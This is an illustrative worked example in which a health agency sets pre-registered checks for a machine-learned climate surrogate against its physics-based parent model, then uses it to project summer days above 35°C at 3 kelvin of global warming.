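### A regional heat projection at 3 kelvin of global warming

Suppose a health agency wants to know how many summer days will exceed 35°C in its region when the globe is 3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The numbers and limits below are illustrative.

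The agency first decides how large an error it can accept. In the recent climate, daily maximum temperatures over the 92 days of summer average 30°C, with a standard deviation of 4 kelvin. If they follow a normal distribution, about 10 days exceed 35°C. With 3.5 kelvin of regional warming and the same spread, about 33 days do. If the surrogate underestimates the warming by 0.5 kelvin, it predicts about 28 days. The agency can tolerate an error of four or five days when planning hospital capacity, so it sets the limit at 0.5 kelvin.

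It then chooses a surrogate whose training data include climates both cooler and warmer than the target, and runs that vary SST and carbon dioxide separately. A physics-based ocean model supplies the SST and sea ice, so the projection doesn't depend on a learned deep ocean. The agency writes down the following conditions before it sees any results:

| Check | What to run | Reject the surrogate if |
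|---|---|---|
| Distance | Compare inputs by place, month and combination | The target lies outside the range of training climates, or its combination of inputs is farther from the data than any successful test case |
| Parent model | Three 30-year parent runs in each climate, withheld from training | The error in regional warming could exceed 0.5 K, or the error in hot days could exceed five |
| Budgets | Energy and water totals in both climates | The energy mismatch changes by more than 0.5 W/m², or water appears without a source |
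| Single forcings | Warm SST alone, then raise CO2 alone | Either regional response has the wrong sign or misses the parent's by more than 0.5 K |
| SST response maps | Warm and cool the ocean patches that most affect the region | A clear parent response is missing or reversed |
| Soil memory | Compare hot summers after wet and dry springs | The surrogate loses most of the parent's difference |
| Other surrogates | Repeat with a surrogate of different design and training data | They differ by more than their parents do, and nobody can explain why |

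The parent comparison has to allow for chance. If average summer temperature varies by 0.8 kelvin from year to year, the standard error of the parent's warming, from 90 years in each climate, is

0.8 · √(1/90 + 1/90) = 0.12 K

The 95 percent margin is therefore about 0.23 kelvin, assuming the surrogate runs are long enough to add almost nothing to it. If the parent warms by 3.5 kelvin and the surrogate by 3.3, the surrogate's error lies between −0.43 and +0.03 kelvin, and the surrogate passes. If the surrogate warms by only 3.1 kelvin, its error could be as large as −0.63 kelvin, and the surrogate fails. More parent runs would narrow the margin, but the agency should decide beforehand whether to allow them.

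Failing the soil check matters less for counting hot days if the surrogate's count matches the parent model's. It should rule out using the surrogate to estimate how long heatwaves last, because dry soil helps them persist. For questions about night-time heat or humidity, the agency would need to compare the surrogate with the parent model separately on those variables.

A surrogate that passes every check can simulate a thousand summers and improve estimates of rare heat, but it does not narrow the uncertainty about how much the region will warm. If other physics-based models give between 2.8 and 4.4 kelvin of warming, the same calculation gives 27 to 41 hot days. The agency should publish that wider range, preferably using a checked surrogate for each of several parent models.

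If the surrogate fails, the agency can still base its hospital plan on the 180 parent years and leave out the estimates of the rarest heatwaves. With a parent like SHiELD, those runs take about 1,500 kilowatt-hours and give the parent's average regional warming to within a quarter of a kelvin.
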